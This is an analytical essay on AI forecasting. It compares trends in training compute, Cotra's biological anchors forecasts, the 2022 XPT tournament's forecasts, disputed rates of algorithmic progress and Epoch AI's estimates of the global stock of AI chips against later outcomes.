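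Carey's upper bound held. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. At the same cost per operation, the run that the trend implied for July 2025 would have cost about $27 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. But the trend stalled long before spending reached his ceilings, when the largest runs cost millions of dollars. Even Grok 4 cost a fortieth of the $20 billion that he thought a private company might spend. Estimates of what developers can afford can therefore rule out a trend's most distant projections, but they don't show when growth will slow.

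Garfinkel was right that the growth in training compute wouldn't last. His prediction that progress would disappoint has held up less well, although he gave no date or measure for judging it. Developers later found ways to get better models from the same compute or less.

### What one model does to a trend line

Sevilla and colleagues, several of them founders of Epoch AI, later used OpenAI's methods to estimate the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Across the 91 models they used from 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. They calculated their confidence intervals by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplying each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

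In the larger dataset, the models from AlexNet to the end of 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, very close to OpenAI's figure, so the slower overall rate doesn't mean that OpenAI miscounted. The models from then until early 2022 gave 4.5 months. Growth was faster within each period than overall because the trend line for the second period starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. OpenAI's period ended with a few enormous runs, and most of the notable models that followed were far smaller.

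Sevilla and colleagues preferred to separate two trends. The compute used to train ordinary models doubled every five to six months throughout. From late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, companies also trained much larger models, whose compute doubled only about every 10 months. OpenAI's trend line was steep because it ran from the ordinary models up to these larger ones. The division fits the data, but Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by eye and set a numerical threshold afterwards. They say other interpretations are possible.

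A single model can have this effect. For example, if six models are released a year apart and their compute doubles every six months, except that the last uses 16 times more than the trend implies, a line fitted to all six shows a doubling every 4.7 months. If the first model is the exception instead, the line shows a doubling every 8.4 months. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's series and near the start of Lyzhov's, so it made OpenAI's trend steeper and Lyzhov's flatter.

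Series made up only of record-setting models are especially vulnerable to this, and Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to them. For the records of 2016 to 2022, their 95% interval for annual growth is about 2-fold to 40-fold with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, and 2-fold to 4-fold without them. Their central estimate of the doubling time with both systems included is one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table.

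### The slower trend since then

A doubling time of 5.7 months means that compute grows 4.3× a year, and later estimates have stayed near that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out, so one giant run affects the trend less than it would if only record-setting models were counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave 4.1× a year for notable models since 2010. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through 12 models since AlexNet and gets 3.5× a year, although its first and last figures imply about 4.8×.

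Agreement among fits to overlapping data doesn't show that the trend could have predicted later training runs. A rough retrospective test can extend the trend from January 2022, where Sevilla and colleagues' line for the large models ended at 8 × 10²³ FLOP, to Grok 4 in July 2025. Nobody published the resulting forecasts at the time.

| Rule | Doubling time | Largest run implied for July 2025 (FLOP) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
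|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.12 |
| All notable models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 |
| Large models only, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 |
| Moore's law | 24 months | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 190 |
| No change | none | 8 × 10²³ | 630 |

The broad trend did best, with a skill of about 0.8 relative to a forecast of no change. The trend for large models did much worse, although those models set the records. Even OpenAI's discredited trend did better. This is one outcome over three and a half years, and a different starting model would change all the ratios, but it suggests how misleading a recent stall can be. Record compute grew only about 1.5-fold a year between AlphaGo Zero and the start of 2022, and then more than 6-fold a year until Grok 4. Forecasts based on the latest few years of records would have been far too high in 2018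 and far too low in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projects total training compute directly, which covers spending and prices but not algorithms. Cotra had forecast all three separately. With a direct projection, the forecaster makes one error instead of several that multiply, but can't see which component is about to stop contributing to growth.

Carey's question about cost applies to the slower trend too. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and writes that the current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". If they continue from Grok 4, a run in July 2030 would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP and cost about $260 billion. That is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment, though cloud companies now invest on a scale he didn't consider. Whether the trend looks affordable depends on modest differences in the estimated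 growth rate of costs, since at Epoch's earlier estimate of 2.4-fold a year, the same run would cost about $40 billion.

Training runs could also stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that means a third of the growth on a log scale, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 2.9× once runs stopped getting longer, and after five years the largest run would use about a fifteenth of the compute it would have used on the old trend. Epoch thinks this could slow growth after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips.

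### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

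Language models first learn to predict huge quantities of text in pre-training, then learn to do tasks well in post-training, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Until about September 2024, pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. Then new methods for training "reasoning" models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

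Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, with Anthropic ahead on programming and customers waiting. This is a plausible inference by outsiders, and OpenAI has not confirmed the compute figures.

The best model no longer came from the largest training run. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some developers did train much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly beat the best smaller ones.

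Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research, including training, and running models for users. GPT-5's training compute excludes the experiments that led to it, so the whole effort probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did, even though the final run took less.

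The change also makes training compute harder to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the compute used to train the large model should count toward the smaller model's total.

In September 2025, Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected post-training, which was growing quickly, to soon make up a large share of the total and to outgrow the available compute in not much more than a year. After that, better models would again need larger runs. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public figure for its training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

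### The missing figures for 2026

The closed frontier models of 2026 have no established public estimates of training compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found none for any closed 2026 release in its sample, which ran to August. In September, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the summary may have lagged behind Epoch's own database, since it also gave an out-of-date figure for the largest data center.

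Two rougher figures are also available, neither of them measured. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts frontier runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which isn't tied to a particular model and is below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. An online essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would give about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. The essay's figure is about 0.6 times that value, which is consistent with the trend, while the *Kardashev* figure is about 0.14 times it, which is consistent with a stall.

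The same essay forecasts a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which means growth of nearly 4× a year. For 2035, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives three scenarios, from 10^31.4 to 10^35.5 FLOP. The highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest.

### Why records stall and jump

The hardware for a much larger run already exists. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the one-third utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied Grok 4's training compute in about ten days, and all the AI chips sold by then could have supplied it in under a day. No company could coordinate all those chips on a single run, and OpenAI needs many of its own to serve customers. Still, the size of the largest run depends on how a few developers choose to use chips they already have. One of them can raise it several-fold, as DeepMind did in 2017, or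 all of them can leave it unchanged for years because the chips are more useful for experiments or for serving customers.

Spending on compute is a steadier guide because it covers all of these uses, however the money is split between large and small runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and is growing about 4-fold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing about 3-fold a year.

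The choice of series also matters to regulators, since some rules apply to any model above a fixed amount of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP the range is 45 to 148. Both ranges are 90% intervals and span a factor of about three. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date should be much steadier, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. That count can stay level even if the largest run grows a lot, but if one developer trained a model with 20 times the compute of any before it, every earlier model would drop out of the range.

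## Forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithms made in 2020 and 2022

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model depends on separate forecasts of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. In 2022, participants in a large forecasting tournament answered nearly the same questions. There is now enough data to check most of their near-term answers.

### How Cotra turned inputs into a date

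Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She began by estimating how much compute that would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation all animals performed during evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude.

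She then multiplied her forecasts of the three inputs to get the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. The probability that a year's compute will be enough is the share of the distribution below it. Her best guesses gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If the requirement is G times what is available today, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the gap closes in log G / log *g* years. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, that is 22 years at 3.6× a year but only 12 years at 10.7×. (Cotra's own growth rates slow down over time, so this is a simplification.)

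Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's figures and her reasons for them. For hardware, Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. The trend from 2008 to 2018 had been slower, but she gave two reasons to expect faster progress: an earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer, and chips designed for AI would, she expected, bring a one-off improvement of about sixfold. She considered her hardware forecasts the numbers in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

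Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required the cost of the most expensive run to double about every six months. Her model has spending double every 2.5 years after that. She thought a company might spend $100 billion on one run by 2040. The largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion each, and she supposed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a project this promising, with the final run accounting for 10% to 50% of the project's cost.

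Cotra spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that researchers could optimize for directly. She therefore assumed that the compute required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

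In 2022 she revised her hardware figures. Her reference chip was already being replaced by a chip that was two to three times better per dollar, large companies paid between a third and a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of their chips' top speed instead of the third she had assumed. Together these corrections raised her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought at the time by a factor of 6 to 13.5, but they did not concern how fast that amount would change. Her revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, although a fall in technology shares had made her a little less confident of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

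### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier short-term tournaments, and 89 experts on existential risk or on particular threats such as AI and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) rounds this to 170 people, half superforecasters and half experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone forecast again. They rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy, and people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

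*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite much debate, experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on the main threats. Experts did revise their forecasts of the cost of the largest training run. Their forecasts started much higher than those of superforecasters, and they lowered them during the discussions, which made them less accurate.

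Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question about AI's inputs, and few of the experts specialized in AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that price-performance would double every 4.1 years. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, calculates yearly growth in that cost from the ends of the participants' 90% ranges for 2024 and 2050, getting 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts.

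The question about algorithms was narrower than Cotra's and covered only improvements in training efficiency on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that Hernandez and Brown had used. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute required would halve every 1.6 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms but far less optimistic about spending.

### Forecasts and outcomes

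Compute per dollar has no single correct value, because chips rarely run at their top speed. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the best available hardware could deliver 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at top speed. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $500 million, which works out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in practice.

Epoch AI estimates that training cost about $50 million for GPT-4 in August 2022 and $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. Assuming steady growth between those two points, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost roughly $300 million.

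| Input | Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome or estimate | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, hardware at top speed | Cotra's 2022 revision, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (in 2023) | 1.1 |
| | Superforecasters, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (in 2023) | 6 |
| FLOP per dollar, achieved in training | Cotra's 2022 revision, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ (Grok 4) | 0.26 |
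| | Superforecasters, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ (Grok 4) | 1.4 |
| Cost of the largest run | Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | 0.5 |
| | Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35 million | About $300 million | 9 |
| | Experts, for 2024 | $60 million | About $300 million | 5 |
| Algorithmic gain over five years | Cotra, general | 2.7× to 5.7× | About 240× | 43 to 90 |
| | Superforecasters, images only | 9× | About 100× | 11 |

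The last two rows compare growth rates rather than resolved forecasts. Cotra's row uses the disputed estimate that language models became 3 times as efficient each year. The superforecasters' row compares the rate they expected for 2024 to 2030 with the rate of about 2.5-fold a year that Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 for earlier vision models.

Nearly all the forecasts of algorithms and spending were too low, except Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run. The errors were much larger for algorithms than for hardware, because errors in a growth rate compound and hardware prices change slowly enough that the rate matters less. After five years, a dollar buys 4 times as much compute at Cotra's rate and 2.3 times as much at the superforecasters' rate. These forecasts are within a factor of 1.4 of the 3.2 times implied by Epoch AI's measured trend for the best chips, about 26% a year.

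The bigger problem with the hardware forecasts was their starting level. Many participants in the tournament relied on an outdated Wikipedia list of prices, so they predicted that computing in 2024 would cost more than it already did in 2022. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Hadshar concludes that Cotra's revised hardware forecast is bound to prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. That is true if the forecasts are judged against the price of computation on chips running at top speed, which suits the tournament's question about the retail price of a chip. But Cotra allowed for chips running below top speed, and the superforecasters came closer to the price that xAI apparently paid for useful computation. That price comes from one run by one company, so it is weak evidence about which forecast was more accurate.

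Cotra's 2020 forecast also contained two errors that roughly cancelled, because she overestimated spending and underestimated computation per dollar by similar factors. Her original hardware forecast for 2025, inferred by removing her later corrections from the revised figure, was about 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. With her forecast spending of $1 billion, the largest training run would use 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. With the revised hardware figure and the same spending, the forecast would have been nearly eight times too high.

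### Why the spending forecasts differed so much

In 2020 Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Tournament participants put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million and noted that record costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. Cotra suspected that the most expensive runs were unpublished and cost two to eight times more than the public ones. Even allowing for that, her forecast looked too high when the tournament opened.

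Most superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text and the prospect of better algorithms making bigger runs unnecessary. One team used an argument like Carey's from 2018, that the old trend would push the cost of a run to an impossible $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. This was a good reason to reject the old trend, but not to expect growth of under 10% a year.

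GPT-4 had probably cost more than $35 million by the time the tournament closed in October 2022, but OpenAI had not released it, so participants couldn't have known. The longer forecasts are harder to excuse. At the superforecasters' implied rate of doubling every 8.4 years, $35 million grows to about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that in 2025, and it cost twice the superforecasters' 95th-percentile figure of $250 million for 2030.

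The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was too low by a factor of 9. Assuming no change from $10 million would have been too low by a factor of 30, so their median has a skill of about 0.4 against that baseline. Epoch AI later found that the cost of training runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year from 2009 to 2022. Extending that rate from $10 million in October 2022 gives $116 million, which is too low by a factor of 2.6, so the superforecasters' skill against the trend is negative.

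Cotra did better, with a forecast that was too high by a factor of two. Assuming no change from GPT-3's $4.6 million would have given a figure too low by a factor of about 110. Assuming growth of 3.1-fold a year would have given about $1.5 billion by July 2025, too high by a factor of three. Neither Cotra nor the tournament's participants had the estimate of 3.1-fold growth, and it is easier to choose the right baseline afterwards. Still, Cotra considered what companies could afford and what would make them willing to pay, which turned out to be a better guide than a few years of flat costs.

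Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025 may be less accurate. She forecast that spending would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, while Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued for three years, the largest training run would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028, compared with about $2.6 billion in her forecast.

### How accurate the tournament was overall

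By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

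Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the questions favored the simple rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

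Experts did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks, although both groups expected too little:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
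| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did no better on inputs than on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's 2023 figure for compute per dollar was already outside their 90% interval for 2024, so they gave hardware that good a probability of about 5% or less, which is lower than the probability they gave to any of the three benchmark scores. The price of computing was fairly predictable only for someone who knew the current price.

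Some technical forecasts were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology would have made these forecasts too pessimistic, so it can't explain the errors on AI.

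### Nobody agrees how fast algorithms are improving

A forecast of algorithmic efficiency needs a starting rate, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate about 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6-fold, with a range of 1- to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold.

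Part of the disagreement is about what counts as equal performance. Ho and colleagues compared how well language models predict ordinary text. This gives a smooth measure over many years, but it misses much of what developers gain from post-training, which may not make a model better at predicting text. *Rosetta Stone* combined scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability, then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. This method captures gains from post-training, but also any gains from preparing models for the tests.

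The MIRI estimate measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that an earlier model already had. It shows faster progress than an average over typical models would, because it uses the most efficient model that reaches each level. Small recent models may also have learned from the output of larger ones, whose compute usually isn't counted in the small model's total. The estimate is a good measure of how soon many developers will be able to copy today's best system, but it is less suitable for predicting how much better the best system will become, because a method that reduces the compute needed for an old result may not bring the same gain at the frontier.

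Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that the apparent rate of progress also depends on the task, varying by an order of magnitude between easy and hard ones. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on the image test that Cotra relied on, while language models had more room to improve.

All these rates compound. The last column below again uses the gap of twelve orders of magnitude, assuming that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

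| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, as Alexander gives it | 1.3× | 3.7× | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7× | 13× | 15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5× | 100× | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, text | 3× | 240× | 12 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, benchmarks | 6× | 7,800× | 9 |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 1 million × | 7 |
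| MIRI, high end | 60× | 780 million × | 5 |

Even the difference between 3-fold and 6-fold annual improvement in efficiency compounds to a factor of 32 over five years. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, Cotra's assumption was 43 to 90 times too low over that period, and if it improved 6-fold, her assumption was roughly 1,400 to 2,900 times too low. If efficiency didn't improve at all, which is the bottom of the *Rosetta Stone* range, her assumption was too high.

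Algorithmic efficiency may well improve at a steady rate, which would make it a slow-moving variable in principle. But forecasters can't use that steadiness while they disagree about the rate. Better measurement of past models would narrow a five-year forecast more than any insight into future research, but it would require compute figures that the leading companies have largely stopped publishing.

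### Whether the inputs were the hard part

Alexander finds most of Cotra's premises right, including that AI has improved mainly through more compute and that better algorithms can be described as a multiplier on that compute. He thinks the forecast date was about twenty years too late because the assumed growth rates were too low. His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which checked Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data. In the models, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the data. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which was 3-fold a year in the data and 1.3-fold in the models.

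Effective compute's annual growth factor was about 3 times the expected one. Algorithms contributed a factor of 2.3 and everything else a factor of 1.3, so algorithms explain about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. After five years, the total error is a factor of about 230, and the algorithmic part alone is about 65. When Crox put Epoch's rates into Davidson's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

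In Hadshar's comparison, by contrast, replacing Cotra's three inputs with the superforecasters' medians moved her model's median from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and the price of compute to fall more slowly. Algorithms made little difference because the two forecasts of them were close together. The superforecasters' 90% range for algorithmic progress was equivalent to 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, which also covers most of Cotra's range. This kind of comparison measures only the effect of differences between forecasts, not errors they share, and both forecasts of algorithmic progress were probably too low.

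By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, already thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that her model used fixed growth rates instead of giving each a probability distribution. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Critics of Alexander's review reply that the hard part is estimating how much compute transformative AI would require, not forecasting the inputs. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, since independent errors partly cancel. With five such guesses, the typical error is a factor of about 4.7. But the method fails if one guess has no connection to the truth, and they think the guess about required compute has none. They see no reason why the computation performed by nematode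 worms, which makes up most of the evolutionary anchor, should be related to how much compute an AI developer needs. Averaging that anchor with others doesn't help if the method for choosing anchors is unsound.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. That shows the model is stable, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong. One critic of the tournament comparison replaced only Cotra's distribution of requirements with one he found reasonable and got a median of about 2030. Crox got the same date from Davidson's model by changing the growth rates. Either correction alone is enough to produce that date, so the popularity of dates around 2030 doesn't show which correction Cotra needed. Making both would give an even earlier date.

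The superforecasters evidently had doubts about more than the model's inputs. With their own medians for price, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be available by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in one year. Some of that difference could reflect the stricter definition, or the time an economy takes to change after the necessary compute exists. Forecasters can check chip prices and estimate training costs, but they won't know how much compute transformative AI requires until somebody builds it, at the earliest.

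## The world's stock of AI chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their accounts. Part of the apparent change in the estimate's growth comes from changes in Epoch's method.

### From company accounts to a number of chips

Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, so its accounts matter most for estimating the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue Nvidia reports for AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Analysts split each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's earnings commentary, and divide each model's share by an estimated average price. At $28,000 a chip, $10 billion of H100 sales would be about 360,000 chips.

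The price is the hardest part to estimate. Reported prices for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some buyers pay for the chip alone and others for a complete server. Epoch uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch's estimates of chip shipments. He said that by October the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100-equivalents, 8% more than Epoch's 10.7 million. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch took Huang's statement into account when it set its model's Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025.

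Evidence on the other designers is thinner. For Google, Epoch relies on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, and on estimates of what each chip costs to make. For Amazon, it uses one company disclosure and the size of some known data centers, and for Huawei, it uses outside analysts. Epoch's table lists Amazon's sales of Trainium2 chips as exactly 125,000 in each of the first three quarters of 2024. These figures come from spreading a longer-term total evenly, so they can't show changes between quarters.

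Most of the 90% intervals for individual chip models and quarters in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The total should be more accurate if the errors are independent, but a mistake that affects every chip, such as overestimating all the prices, wouldn't cancel out. A constant error matters less for growth, because a count that is 15% too low every year still gives the correct growth rate.

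### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Developers now widely use this low-precision format to train and run models. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

These speeds come from specification sheets, but in practice chips often wait for data, so their memory and the links between them also matter. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped (the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory) has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their computing capacity. This helps explain why the capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a new index published by Epoch in November 2026 includes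 memory and communication between chips.

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents. But it sold for about $12,000 in 2024, more than 40% of the price of an H100. Chinese buyers had fewer alternatives, which may partly explain the price, but they were probably also paying for qualities that H100-equivalents don't measure.

The count also includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said "within weeks".

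Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, but so far this makes little difference. The 2022 sales in its table total about 0.3 million H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of those chips would have reduced the stock at the end of 2025 by less than 2%.

### Why growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from the periods they cover rather than from a slowdown during 2026.

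For the January estimate, Epoch fitted one straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales since 2022. Its table shows sales rising 5.9-fold in a year, from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. A year at that pace followed by seven quarters at 2.5-fold a year averages 3.4-fold a year. The January estimate therefore averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. Growth slowed around the start of 2024, two years before Epoch published that higher estimate.

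Changes in coverage may also have made January's estimate too high. Epoch's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. Epoch puts these companies' share of production at the time below 10% and expects the missing data to have little effect on the growth rate. But in Epoch's table, they account for about a quarter of the H100-equivalents sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, including them would lower the January estimate from 3.3-fold to roughly 2.9-fold.

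The totals have a similar problem. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that data Epoch released on January 8, 2026 showed more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch put the total at about 20 million. Both figures cover chips sold by the end of 2025, but in January Epoch had only partial data for the last quarter.

Growth may also have slowed during 2026. Epoch finds some evidence of this, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since by July Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its next generation, Rubin. A new generation can raise computing power much faster than the number of chips. When Blackwell arrived in the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 12% more H100, H200 and B200 chips than in the previous quarter, with about 50% more combined computing power. Epoch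 reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their computing power doubled.

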